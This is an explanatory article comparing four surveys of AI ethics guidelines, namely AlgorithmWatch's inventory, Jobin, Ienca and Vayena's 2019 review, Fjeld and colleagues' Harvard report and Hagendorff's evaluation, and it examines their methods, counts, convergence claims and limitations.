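# AlgorithmWatch's AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory compared with three other surveys of AI ethics principles

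## AlgorithmWatch's inventory: what it collected and what it found

An AI ethics guideline is a document in which an organisation sets out how people ought to develop or use artificial intelligence (AI), without the force of law. Companies, governments, trade unions, universities, professional bodies and the Pontifical Academy for Life have all issued them. Guidelines usually consist of principles, each a single value or demand such as privacy or transparency. By 2019 there were so many guidelines that researchers began to survey them and ask whether their issuers agreed with one another. Four such surveys appeared in 2019 and 2020: an online inventory by the German organisation AlgorithmWatch, a systematic review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), the Harvard report *Principled Artificial Intelligence* by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, and an evaluation by Thilo Hagendorff.

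Guidelines are a form of soft law, meaning rules and recommendations that aim to guide conduct but are not legally binding. One example is the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019, which a group of 52 experts wrote for the European Commission. Larsson (2021) notes in *AI in the EU* that the group explicitly said its text offered no guidance on complying with existing law. The digital-rights group Access Now and two consumer organisations, all with seats in the expert group, supported the guidelines in Access Now's *AI ethics guidance a first step* (2019) but said that the EU still had to secure people's rights.

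One reason so many guidelines appeared between 2016 and 2019 was the absence of law. According to *Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis by the German think tank cep, the United States and China had so far decided against regulating AI because both feared that strict rules would make them less competitive. Investment was already large in 2016, when cep puts it at about €15 billion in North America, €8 billion in Asia and €2.6 billion in Europe. Many people still wanted standards, so research centres, industry groups and international organisations wrote their own. Large technology companies drafted principles in 2018, and the EU, the OECD (a club of mostly wealthy countries) and Beijing followed in 2019, as the *Berlin Policy Journal* reported in *The Devil's in the Detail*. Critics thought companies also hoped to avoid legislation by showing that they regulated themselves,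 a tactic the critics called "ethics washing".

AlgorithmWatch made the largest of the four collections. It began as an initiative of Lorena Jaume-Palasí, Lorenz Matzat, Matthias Spielkamp and Katharina Zweig. According to its *Transparency & Governance reporting*, it became a non-profit company in Berlin in 2017 and had 26 employees and interns in June 2026. It works on automated decision-making (ADM), its term for systems that make or prepare decisions by algorithm, whether or not anyone calls them AI, so the inventory also includes guidelines on big data and a European code of practice on disinformation. AlgorithmWatch also takes part in the debate, and its *Vision, Mission & Values* lists campaigning for "effective transparency and accountability mechanisms" among its tasks. This probably explains why its inventory covers who can enforce a guideline but not what the guideline demands.

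### From launch to archive

The inventory went online in April 2019, the month under which the IEEE Standards Association's *News & Events* lists the launch. The exact day is uncertain, but it was most likely 8 April or later that month, because AlgorithmWatch's announcement, *Launch of our 'AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory'*, linked to a report on the final version of the EU guidelines, which came out on 8 April.

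AlgorithmWatch called this first list a starting point. It assumed it had missed many guidelines, either because it lacked the language skills or because their issuers had hardly publicised them, and it asked readers to submit missing ones through an online form. Veronika Thiel, Leonard Haas and Sebastian Gießler evaluated the submissions and maintained the database. On the inventory's information page (2020), AlgorithmWatch thanks 28 outside contributors by name "and many more". It doesn't list there the databases or search terms someone would need to repeat the search, so there is no way to estimate what share of the world's guidelines the inventory includes.

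AlgorithmWatch upgraded the inventory on 28 April 2020. Haas and Gießler (2020), in *In the realm of paper tigers*, presented a database with revised categories, a search function and filters, and reported more than 160 guidelines. AlgorithmWatch stopped accepting submissions in April 2024. It said that it had built the inventory from its own resources, without dedicated funding, could no longer maintain it, and had failed to crowdsource the work. The list remains online as an archive.

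On the home page, AlgorithmWatch gives April 2020 as the date of the last update, and no entry is dated later than 2020. The form stayed open for four more years, but the list still shows the field as it stood in spring 2020.

### Sorting by compliance

Each entry lists the document's title, its issuer, the type of issuer, a country and usually a year. It also has one of three labels, based on whether the issuer has the means to enforce compliance.

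A *binding agreement* comes from an organisation that can sanction a breach. AlgorithmWatch intends this category for guidelines from government institutions and professional associations, certificates that the issuer can revoke, and guidelines from companies with an internal body, such as an ethics board or an ombudsperson, that receives reports of violations and can at least question the company's decision. AlgorithmWatch gives this label to Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. A *voluntary commitment* is a clear promise with no stated consequence for breaking it. These include codes of conduct and oaths, such as Google's Objectives for AI Applications and a French Hippocratic oath for data scientists. A *recommendation* is addressed to other people or calls for measures that the issuer could not carry out itself. One example is the Toronto Declaration, by Amnesty International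 and Access Now.

AlgorithmWatch deliberately excluded laws from the inventory. It reasoned that laws are binding by definition, so applying the three labels to them would be pointless, and that comparing a company's guidelines with legislation would reveal little. It did include the reports and strategies that accompany lawmaking.

The sorting rule strongly affects how documents are classified. In a 2020 German analysis, FIfF, an association of computer scientists, classified documents by name, assuming that pledges and oaths are binding while principles only declare an intention. Under AlgorithmWatch's rule, an oath without sanctions is voluntary, however solemn its wording.

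The labels describe only compliance, and AlgorithmWatch warns that they are unsuitable for judging the quality of a document's ethics. AlgorithmWatch also did not code the documents, which would have meant labeling passages by subject so that the subjects could be counted across texts. Someone who wants to know how many of the guidelines mention privacy has to open them one by one. This limits the inventory's use for studying agreement, because it shows who published each document, when, and what power there is to enforce it, but not which principles recur.

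### What AlgorithmWatch observed in 2019 and 2020

In the 2019 text of its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, AlgorithmWatch reported that all the frameworks contained similar principles on transparency, equality and non-discrimination, accountability, and safety. Some added demands, such as that AI should benefit society or protect human rights.

That is an early claim of convergence, the finding that the same principles recur across guidelines from different issuers. It is weak evidence, best taken as the impression of well-informed readers, because AlgorithmWatch published no tally to support it. In the same text, AlgorithmWatch said that it could not offer a comprehensive analysis and doubted that anyone ever would, given that one guideline, *Ethically Aligned Design* by the engineers' association IEEE, runs to 290 pages and the comments on the EU's draft run to 650.

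In 2019, AlgorithmWatch also observed that most of the frameworks had been drawn up by coalitions, or by institutions such as universities that then invited others to sign. Only a few companies had written their own. The documents consisted overwhelmingly of declarations, such as a promise to keep data sets free of bias, and few explained how to put them into practice. Almost all were voluntary, and only three or four indicated some form of oversight or an enforcement mechanism, meaning a way for the issuer to sanction or correct a breach.

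A year later the collection had grown to more than 160 documents, but the findings had hardly changed. Haas and Gießler found practical enforcement mechanisms in ten of them. The private sector relied heavily on voluntary commitments, while state bodies mostly made recommendations to administrations. Many documents were presented as an orientation aid or a proposal, which played down their reach. The overwhelming majority came from Europe and the United States.

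### The archived list under a recount

AlgorithmWatch gives the number of guidelines in the inventory as 167 on the home page and 173 on the information page, and does not explain the difference. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021), which drew its sample from the inventory, put the total at 172. The entries themselves support the figure of 167. Queen Mary University of London's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, a copy of the list from early 2024 for a project that was to summarise every document, numbers the entries up to 168 but skips 38, which leaves 167.

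| Issuer | Binding agreement | Voluntary commitment | Recommendation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private sector | 4 | 22 | 15 | 41 |
| Government | 3 | 3 | 36 | 42 |
| Civil society | 0 | 6 | 33 | 39 |
| Academia, associations and others | 1 | 13 | 31 | 45 |
| Total | 8 | 44 | 115 | 167 |

The recount supports most of what Haas and Gießler reported. Private, governmental and civil-society issuers have nearly equal shares. Companies tend to issue voluntary commitments and governments tend to issue recommendations, and 119 of the entries come from Europe or the United States. The recount differs only on the number of enforceable documents, with eight entries labelled binding compared with the ten reported in the April 2020 article.

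Four of the inventory's entries date from 2016, 25 from 2017, and 50 each from 2018 and 2019; another 23 have no date. In 2019 AlgorithmWatch had found only around ten documents from outside 2018 and 2019. The later list has 36 from before 2018, so part of its growth came from older texts that the first search had missed. Part of the apparent surge in 2018 may therefore reflect where people looked first.

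Three documents appear twice. The French report *For a meaningful Artificial Intelligence* appears under both the French AI strategy and Mission Villani, the mission that wrote it. The Internet Society's policy paper on machine learning appears under both "Internet Society" and "The Internet Society". A paper on gender inclusion appears under both W20, a women's group attached to the G20, and the Web Foundation. Without these repeats, the list has 164 entries.

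Some of the entries are hardly guidelines. They include a research agenda from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a *New York Times* article entitled "Seeking Ground Rules for A.I.", and a strategic plan for research and development from the White House's science and technology council. The details of the entries are also unreliable in places. AlgorithmWatch files the company OpenAI under civil society and a UNESCO study under France. It places the software firm Sage in the United States, while Jobin and colleagues place it in the United Kingdom. The EU's guidelines, perhaps the best known of all, are still listed under the title of their draft.

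These problems matter more for the binding label than they would for a reading list, because only eight entries are labelled binding and each doubtful one shifts the count by an eighth. One of the eight is an "Advisory Statement" by Canada's National Research Council, a title that suggests it is not binding. AlgorithmWatch also applied its rule unevenly to professional bodies. It classed the Association for Computing Machinery's statement on algorithmic transparency as binding, but the German Society of Informatics' ethical guidelines as voluntary.

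The clearest error is Google's binding entry, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), which was a panel of eight outsiders and not a document containing principles. Google announced the council on 26 March 2019 and ended it on 4 April, according to an update to the announcement, Walker (2019), *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. The council had therefore probably ended before the inventory opened, and it had certainly ended by the time AlgorithmWatch revised its categories a year later. Even while it existed, it fitted the definition badly. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, described a group that would meet four times in 2019 and offer "diverse perspectives to inform our work", and he did not mention complaints or any power over Google's decisions.

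Removing ATEAC leaves seven binding entries. Correcting the errors would, if anything, lower the number of guidelines backed by any sanction, so AlgorithmWatch's main finding that there are very few still holds.

### The "window-dressing" argument

Based on that finding, AlgorithmWatch argued in 2019 that when a company or public authority commits itself to ethics guidelines without setting up a governance mechanism, observers may justifiably assume that the guidelines are "mere window-dressing". The organisation then has to prove that it means to follow its own rules.

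The claim is that a promise an organisation can break without consequence should earn little trust until something backs it. This does not require proof that any particular issuer is insincere. AlgorithmWatch also conceded that such promises are not meaningless. Once an organisation has made one in public, advocacy groups, academics and its own employees can try to hold it to its word.

Still, the inventory supports the charge less broadly than "ten of more than 160" suggests. Most of the entries, 115 of 167, are recommendations. Amnesty International cannot sanction a government that ignores the Toronto Declaration, and nobody would call the declaration window-dressing for that reason. The charge makes sense for organisations that bind themselves, which means the 52 binding agreements and voluntary commitments. Eight of those 52 have the binding label, about 15%, against 5% of the whole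 list. That is a low share, though three times as high. (The line is not perfectly clean, since some of the recommendations come from companies writing about their own field.)

A second difficulty is that readers often cannot tell from a guideline whether the organisation has the means to enforce it. Google's Objectives for AI Applications count as voluntary, yet Walker wrote in 2019 of an "internal governance structure and processes" for implementing the company's principles. An outsider could not easily check whether that structure ever stopped anything. AlgorithmWatch would presumably reply that this is why it puts the burden of proof on the company.

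Haas and Gießler went further in 2020 and asked whether guidelines that nobody can apply or enforce might do more harm than having none. Their best example was the IEEE, the world's largest professional association of engineers. Facebook, Google and Twitter did not implement its guidelines, even though many of their engineers were members. This shows that a guideline can fail, but not that it made matters worse, and Haas and Gießler left that question open.

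They also argue for the other side in an essay on the inventory's information page, saying that guidelines shape what researchers and companies expect of a technology and which projects get attention. They observe that companies and institutions introducing AI systems now talk about algorithmic bias almost by default. If so, a text can have effects even if it isn't enforced, and it matters who writes it. *No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta on AlgorithmWatch's site, reports that industry representatives in the EU's expert group succeeded in deleting the unalterable ethical principles from the guidelines. The representatives would have had little reason to do this if everyone had expected the guidelines to be ignored.

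The end of Google's AI ethics council gives some idea of how the accountability in AlgorithmWatch's concession can work. Within a week of the council's announcement, one member had declined the invitation, and Google's staff had petitioned against another, whom outside advocates also criticized, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. Employees and outsiders had forced Google to retreat on a public commitment to ethics without any formal mechanism to help them. However, they were objecting to who sat on the council. Nobody had caught Google breaking one of its principles, and the pressure ended the body that was meant to provide oversight.

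## Jobin, Ienca and Vayena's review of 84 guidelines

AlgorithmWatch sorted guidelines by who could enforce them but did not count the principles they contained. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, researchers at ETH Zurich, did so for 84 guidelines. Their review appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 2 September 2019, according to Science|Business' *Who should write the rules for AI?* (2019). It found that issuers were converging on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. It also found that issuers often meant different things by the same word.

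### How the search reached 84 documents

The study is a scoping review, a survey that follows a written search protocol to map what has been published on a question. No database of AI guidelines existed, so Jobin and colleagues adapted a protocol from PRISMA, a reporting standard for systematic reviews, and piloted it before collecting documents.

They began with four web pages of links, which led to 68 documents. They excluded 38 of these as ineligible and three as duplicates. They then ran six Google searches, for "AI principles", "AI guidelines", "ethical AI" and the same phrases with "artificial intelligence" written out. They opened the first 30 results of each search, looking for principles and for articles that mentioned them. They screened the remaining results up to the 200th, another 1,020 links, for principles only. Next they used citation chaining, searching the documents already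 found for references to others, until it turned up nothing new. They also watched for new publications until 23 April 2019, which was just late enough to include the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

| Stage | New documents | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Four pages of links | 27 | 27 |
| Google results 1–30 | 10 | 37 |
| Articles among those results | 3 | 40 |
| Google results 31–200 | 15 | 55 |
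| Citation chaining | 17 | 72 |
| Monitoring until 23 April 2019 | 12 | 84 |

The choice of search stages affected which kinds of documents the review included. The supplementary table gives the stage at which the researchers found each text, and none of the 27 from the link pages is by a company (the researchers classed OpenAI as a non-profit). They found 13 of the review's 19 company guidelines through Google searches.

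To qualify, a document had to come from an institution, deal with AI or something equivalent such as algorithms or machine learning, and express a preference for some course of action. It also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, the languages the researchers spoke. They excluded legislation, official standards, books, journalism, academic articles and blog articles, although one of the 84 is a post from the software company Unity's blog.

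For some long reports, the researchers analysed only the part that set out principles. In the House of Lords report *AI in the UK*, this was a single section proposing five principles for an "AI code". A value that the Lords discussed only elsewhere in the report would therefore not count.

### Who issued them

The public sector issued 26 of the documents (18 from government agencies and eight from intergovernmental bodies) and the private sector issued 23 (19 from companies and four from industry alliances). Most of the others came from research institutions (nine), non-profits (seven) and professional associations (seven). Issuers addressed 24 of the documents only to themselves, their staff or their members, and 27 to several groups. Another 13 named no audience.

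The United States accounts for 21 documents and the United Kingdom for 13, together more than a third of the total. No African or South American country appears on its own. The preprint has 20 and 14 because it places in the UK one foundation that the published version places in the US. Jobin and colleagues counted 19 documents for the European Union but left out the UK, which was still a member. Including the UK would bring the EU's total to 32, well above the US total. They also listed a charter on AI in the courts under the EU, although it comes from a body of the Council of Europe, a separate organisation that then had 47 member states.

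The 84 documents come from at most 78 issuers, although Science|Business reported that the researchers had counted 84 "groups". The AI Now Institute, an American research centre, has three reports in the set, and IBM, Intel and Microsoft have two documents each. The IEEE has two versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*. If a principle appears in both versions, that shows only that the IEEE kept it.

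### From 3,457 codes to eleven principles

One researcher read the texts and tagged every relevant passage, taking the labels from the wording rather than from a ready-made list. This produced 3,457 codes. About a third of them, 1,180, concerned ethical principles. The rest covered topics such as data quality, risks, the people involved, and measures like certification.

Two researchers then grouped the codes into themes, drawing on the ethics literature. They identified thirteen ethical categories, then merged two into others with similar meanings, leaving eleven. A document counts towards a principle if it contains passages under any of that principle's labels, even if it doesn't name the principle. For example, a call for "safety" counts as non-maleficence.

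In June 2020, Ienca and Vayena published an update for the Council of Europe, *AI Ethics Guidelines*, which applied the same eleven categories to 116 documents. The table gives both sets of counts.

| Principle | Examples of what it covers | 2019 (of 84) | 2020 (of 116) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | explainability, disclosure | 73 (87%) | 101 (87%) |
| Justice and fairness | bias, equality, redress | 68 (81%) | 97 (84%) |
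| Non-maleficence | safety, security, prevention of harm | 60 (71%) | 84 (72%) |
| Responsibility | accountability, liability | 60 (71%) | 79 (68%) |
| Privacy | personal information | 47 (56%) | 74 (64%) |
| Beneficence | well-being, common good | 41 (49%) | 58 (50%) |
| Freedom and autonomy | consent, choice | 34 (40%) | 48 (41%) |
| Trust | trust | 28 (33%) | 41 (35%) |
| Sustainability | environment, energy | 14 (17%) | 20 (17%) |
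| Dignity | dignity | 13 (15%) | 20 (17%) |
| Solidarity | social security, cohesion | 6 (7%) | 10 (9%) |

No principle appears in every document in either year. Even transparency is missing from 11 of the 84. Jobin and colleagues wrote of convergence on five principles, meaning the five that appear in more than half of the documents. That threshold is fairly arbitrary. Beneficence, the principle of doing good, fell two documents short of it in 2019 and appeared in exactly half of the documents in 2020.

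The ranking also depends partly on how the researchers defined the categories. Justice and fairness includes 16 labels, among them diversity, accessibility and the right to challenge a decision, whereas trust and dignity have one or two words each. A broader category will match more documents. Breadth can't fully explain the ranking, though, because privacy is a narrow category and still appears in 47 documents.

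A missing principle is also hard to interpret. One of the 84 documents, *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* (Diakopoulos, Friedler, Arenas and colleagues, 2016), was written by thirteen researchers from universities, Google and Microsoft. They explained that they had deliberately left privacy off their list because others had covered it well, but that they thought it important and encouraged readers to consider it. Counting only the listed principles would miss their support for privacy.

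### What issuers meant by transparency

Jobin and colleagues counted how many issuers raised each principle and compared what they wrote about it. The issuers differed on what a principle means, why it matters, which issues and people it applies to, and how to put it into practice. These differences appeared under all eleven principles, including transparency, the most common.

The oldest of the 84 documents is a set of robotics principles from 2011 by a British research funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). In the draft wording that Winfield gives in *draft ethical principles of robotics*, designers should not use robots to deceive vulnerable people, and a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". A care robot could be transparent in this sense by being obviously a robot, even if nobody could explain its decisions. Diakopoulos and colleagues, by contrast,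 wanted developers to be able to explain an algorithm's decisions, and the data behind them, to users in non-technical terms.

Issuers also gave different reasons for wanting transparency. Most said it would reduce harm and improve AI, some said it would help meet legal requirements or win trust, and a few presented it as part of democracy. The reason affects how much transparency is enough, because a company that wants its customers' trust can stop explaining once they are satisfied, but a regulator looking for harm can't. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, proposed making sure that AI meets public expectations instead of demanding that people be able to understand it.

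The third difference is the principle's audience. Diakopoulos and colleagues addressed developers and product managers, for whom transparency is a design task. UNI Global Union's *10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2017) is a list of demands for unions, shop stewards and workers to make of employers. OECD's *Ethical artificial intelligence* (2018) summarises it as giving workers the right to demand transparency about an AI system's decisions and outcomes and its underlying algorithms.

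The proposals vary most on the fourth point, how to put transparency into practice. Various issuers wanted AI developers and users to disclose their source code, the data they use, the limitations of their systems, or their investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed audits, while the private sector proposed most of the technical solutions. In their update, Ienca and Vayena divided the proposals into two groups. The first concerns algorithms and aims to make systems' outputs understandable to experts. Companies tend to reduce transparency to this. The second concerns people, and includes telling them what they need to know when a system uses their data and forbidding conflicts of interest between AI companies and the bodies that oversee them. Governments and non-governmental organisations called for this second kind more often.

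Most of these demands are compatible. An employer could label its chatbot as a machine, explain its decisions, publish the code and admit auditors. The example of transparency therefore shows that issuers can use the same word while agreeing on little of what it requires, but it is weaker evidence that they oppose one another.

Other principles in the top five are better evidence of that. Under responsibility, the software firm Sage suggested holding AI accountable much as one would a human, whereas the EPSRC's principles make humans the responsible agents and UNI Global Union wanted a ban on attributing responsibility to robots. The EPSRC draft opposes robots designed mainly to kill or harm people "except in the interests of national security", while UNI Global Union wanted to ban lethal autonomous weapons outright. Jobin and colleagues cite both documents under non-maleficence, so two opposed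 positions on robot weapons can add to the same count.

### Fairness against control over data

Even if everyone agreed on what each principle meant, two principles could still conflict. The researchers' main example is the conflict between reducing bias and protecting privacy and autonomy. A system trained on few examples from some group is likely to make more mistakes about its members, and one remedy is to collect larger and more diverse datasets. Protecting privacy and autonomy, however, means giving people more control over their data. Under those headings, some issuers recommended data minimisation (collecting no more than necessary), and Norway's data protection authority included the freedom to withdraw consent.

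The people who refuse or withdraw are unlikely to be a random sample, so respecting their choice could reopen the gaps that the larger dataset should have closed. Some issuers recommended differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that results reveal little about any one person. This helps protect people whose data is in the set, but it doesn't help those who don't want to be included.

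The conflict can even arise inside one document. Jobin and colleagues cite Microsoft's guidelines for conversational AI as a source both for acquiring diverse training data and for data minimisation. A developer who follows the guidelines still has to decide how much data is enough.

Similarly, some issuers want to avoid harm regardless of the benefits, while others accept some harm if the benefits outweigh it. The result depends on whose well-being counts and who weighs the harms and benefits. Jobin and colleagues concluded that it remained unclear which principles should take priority and how to resolve conflicts between them, and warned that this uncertainty could undermine attempts at a global agenda for ethical AI.

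### Limits and later checks

Jobin and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Guidelines are grey literature, which scholarly databases do not index, so a search for them is harder to repeat and more open to bias than a search for journal articles. Google personalises its results, which the researchers tried to counter by logging out, deleting cookies and searching widely. Their sample probably leans towards English-language documents. Coding also involves judgement. A second researcher helped to check it, but the paper gives no figure for how often the two agreed, so readers can't tell how much the counts would change if different researchers did the coding.

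The sample was also soon out of date. By September 2019, Jobin put the number of guidelines at more than 90. Ienca told Science|Business that the study was an attempt at synthesis, "not a conclusion".

The 2020 update addresses some of these concerns. Ienca and Vayena added Spanish and Dutch and left out intergovernmental bodies, yet the ranking stayed almost the same. The largest shift was in privacy, which rose by eight percentage points. But this is not an independent test, because they used the 2019 review as one of their starting lists, kept its categories, and supplemented their reading with a program that marked a theme as present if it found a single matching term. The stable figures suggest that the result does not depend on the exact sample, but they cannot show that another team would have formed the same eleven groups.

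Corrêa and colleagues provide a better check. In 2023, they identified 17 principles in 200 guidelines, and *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) reports that their top five were similar to those of the 2019 review. The two samples may well overlap, but the reviews used different categories, so the top five are less likely to be an artefact of one team's coding.

Researchers still use the 2019 list. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), a study of people's preferences among ethical principles, relies on it but notes that there is little evidence that such guidelines have meaningfully changed how developers design AI. The work it cites for this dates from 2019, too early to settle the matter, but surveys of developers published between 2022 and 2024 suggest a similar conclusion. Developers generally understood at least some of the ethical implications of their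 work but reported pressure to put performance and innovation first.

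## Two selective surveys: Fjeld and colleagues, and Hagendorff

Jobin and colleagues tried to find every guideline that met their criteria, while two other surveys used smaller, hand-picked sets of documents. Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard chose 36 prominent documents and compared them principle by principle. Thilo Hagendorff, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen, chose 22. He also asked what the guidelines left out and whether they changed anyone's behaviour.

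### Fjeld and colleagues: eight themes in 36 documents

In early 2018, Jessica Fjeld seemed to hear of a new set of AI principles every other day, according to *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*, from the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's institute for research on the internet and society. The same vocabulary kept coming up, but Fjeld couldn't tell how similar the documents were and wanted "some kind of yardstick". *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) therefore compared 36 such documents side by side.

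Fjeld and colleagues used purposive sampling, choosing documents deliberately for their influence and variety instead of collecting all of them or drawing at random. They left out legislation and documents about a single technology, such as self-driving cars. Their percentages therefore describe these 36 documents and are not estimates for guidelines in general. Agreement among the documents is more impressive because their issuers are so different, but less impressive because people who write prominent documents tend to read one another's work.

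The team identified 47 principles and grouped them into eight themes. A document counts towards a theme if it contains at least one of the theme's principles.

| Theme | Principles in the theme | Share of the 36 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 6 | 100% |
| Privacy | 8 | 97% |
| Accountability | 10 | 97% |
| Transparency and explainability | 8 | 94% |
| Safety and security | 4 | 81% |
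| Professional responsibility | 5 | 78% |
| Human control of technology | 3 | 69% |
| Promotion of human values | 3 | 69% |

These shares are higher than those in the review by Jobin and colleagues, where no principle appeared in every document. Part of the reason is again that the categories are broad. Accountability covers ten principles, from legal liability and audits to responsibility for the environment. The four themes with six or more principles all reach at least 94%, while the four with five or fewer stay at 81% or below. This pattern is a reason not to read much into the gap between, say, accountability and human control, though it doesn't prove that breadth produced the ranking. A team may well split a popular subject into more principles because there is more material to divide.

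Fjeld and colleagues concluded that a consensus was growing around the eight themes, which they called a "normative core". Their claim was about subjects, not rules. Like Jobin and colleagues, they found that the documents interpret individual principles differently, and in their abstract they called the global conversation about AI "fractured".

Of the 36 documents, 64% refer to human rights, but only five use them as the framework for the whole text. This difference matters because human rights, unlike most AI principles, are backed by treaties that bind the states that have ratified them. If most issuers had started from those treaties instead of mentioning human rights in passing, their agreement would have had a basis in a common legal text.

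The team also warned that it had fixed its categories early, using documents mostly from the United States and the European Union. Its example is a Japanese principle of fair competition, which had no proper place in the scheme. Publication plans may have contributed to this. Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic (2019) had already released a draft chart of the findings for public comment in June 2019, seven months before the report. Rebuilding the scheme after that would have meant coding every document again.

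The early categories could not have created false agreement, because a document that omitted privacy would still have shown a gap. They could, however, hide what was distinctive about later documents. If several Asian or African issuers had shared a concern that the first American and European texts lacked, the table would not show it. The result is better evidence that other issuers took up American and European concerns than that issuers worldwide had no others.

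### Hagendorff's 22 guidelines

Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, calls his survey "semi-systematic". He searched six databases, including Google Scholar and the preprint server SSRN, and followed every link in the first 25 results. He then looked through the references and checked the result against AlgorithmWatch's inventory.

Of these documents, he kept those that tried to cover AI ethics as a whole. He rejected anything more than five years old, anything not in English, and guidelines concerned with a single country, such as the House of Lords report. He made exceptions for the European Union, the United States and China as the three largest AI "superpowers". He rejected corporate policies except a few that press coverage had made well known, such as those of Google, Microsoft and IBM.

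He did not apply these rules evenly. He excluded guidelines about algorithms rather than AI but kept *Principles for Accountable Algorithms*, and he excluded texts on one aspect of the subject but kept *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which analyses ways to abuse the technology. The 22 documents also come from only 18 issuers. The AI Now Institute contributed four annual reports and the IEEE two versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*, so a single concern of AI Now's can be counted four times.

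Hagendorff checked each document for 22 issues. He marked an issue as present if the document discussed it explicitly in at least one paragraph. He counted brief mentions only in texts so short that they contained nothing else. This gave the following counts.

| Guidelines (of 22) | Issues |
|---|---|
| 18 | privacy; fairness, non-discrimination and justice |
| 17 | accountability |
| 16 | transparency; safety and cybersecurity; common good, sustainability and well-being |
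| 12 | human oversight and auditing |
| 11 | solidarity, inclusion and social cohesion |
| 10 | explainability; links between science and policy; laws and the legal status of AI |
| 9 | future of employment and workers' rights |
| 8 | research funding; public education; military use and arms races; particular fields such as health |
| 7 | human autonomy; diversity among AI developers |
| 4 | certification of AI products |
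| 3 | protection of whistleblowers |
| 2 | cultural differences; hidden costs such as energy and low-paid labour |

The marking rule is stricter than that of Jobin and colleagues, who counted any relevant passage, but it favours short texts. Microsoft's 75-word principles received six marks, some for little more than a keyword. The same keyword in the IEEE's 108,000-word second version would not have received a mark without a paragraph of discussion.

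Hagendorff also compared guidelines by issuer and found that those from industry covered 9.1 issues on average, while those from science covered 10.8. The gap looks small because he classified the IEEE, a professional association, as industry, and its two documents cover the most issues in that group. Without them, the industry average falls to 6.8.

### Technical fixes and the ethics of care

Hagendorff noticed that the most common issues are ones for which engineers have developed, or could develop, technical fixes. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appear in about 80% of the guidelines, and researchers have devised methods for training systems on data without exposing individuals, measuring bias, and explaining a model's outputs. Several technology companies already offered software for reducing bias. Issues that are hard to express in mathematics, such as the working conditions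 of people who label training data, are among the least mentioned.

If he is right, the agreement that the surveys found is partly agreement on problems that engineers can handle. Issuers would be endorsing the demands that are easiest for them to meet, and a company could meet many of these demands without changing what it sells or to whom.

Hagendorff's own table supports this only in part. The common good, sustainability and well-being together have 16 mentions, as many as safety, although there is no formula for the common good. Explainability has only ten, fewer than solidarity, despite the enormous technical effort devoted to it. Accountability is also a doubtful example of a technical issue, because in the Harvard scheme it includes liability, appeals and monitoring bodies, all of which need institutions. Even where the pattern holds, the causation could be reversed, with engineers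 writing tools for bias and privacy because scandals and laws had made those subjects urgent.

Hagendorff interprets the pattern through a distinction that the psychologist Carol Gilligan drew in the 1980s between an ethics of justice, which reasons from rules and rights, and an ethics of care, which starts from relationships and particular people's needs. Gilligan associated the first typically with men and the second with women. Hagendorff argues that AI guidelines are a product of the ethics of justice. They treat a system as an isolated object that experts can optimise, and they seldom discuss care, welfare or the social and ecological networks around it.

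To connect this with gender, he counted the authors and found that women made up 41.7% of those he could identify. The share fell to 31.3% without the four reports by AI Now, an organisation led by women. It was lowest, at 7.7%, for *Principles for Accountable Algorithms*, which he describes as focused mainly on technical solutions. He found that the AI Now reports came closest to an ethics of care, because they describe AI as part of a larger web of dependencies.

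This is weak evidence for a claim about gender. He could count authors for only 11 of the 22 documents, and most of the contrast comes from one organisation, AI Now. It studies the social consequences of AI, which could explain its interest in context whoever leads it. The argument about care doesn't depend on the claim about gender, though. A hospital could buy a triage system that is private, unbiased and explainable, and still do nothing to ensure that patients get enough of a nurse's time. A checklist built from the most common principles would not reveal the problem.

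### The list of omissions and the case of AGI

Hagendorff's list of missing topics follows from the same concern with context. Hardly any guidelines discussed political abuse such as automated propaganda, deepfakes or election fraud. Only the Montréal Declaration and AI Now's 2019 report explicitly addressed democratic control of AI. Almost none dealt with the hidden burdens of the technology, such as lithium mining, electronic waste, energy use and badly paid "clickwork". None mentioned industry funding of university research. He also found no detailed discussion of where algorithms make better or worse decisions than people.

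Hagendorff acknowledges that his selection affects the list. Robot ethics is missing, for example, because he excluded guidelines on robots. He also thinks some omissions are justified, including machine consciousness and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across most kinds of work. He calls these technologies "purely speculative". He says the guidelines do not discuss AGI, and suggests this is because most were written by computer scientists, who are less ready to speculate than philosophers. In the preprint, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), he made the stronger claim that none of the guidelines discussed the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats.

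The documents in his sample contradict his claim. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contain 23 principles, the last five under the heading "Longer-term Issues". Principles 21 to 23 call for planning for "catastrophic or existential risks", strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves, and building superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

OpenAI's Charter is almost entirely about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In it, OpenAI commits to making AGI safe. It also promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to AGI first.

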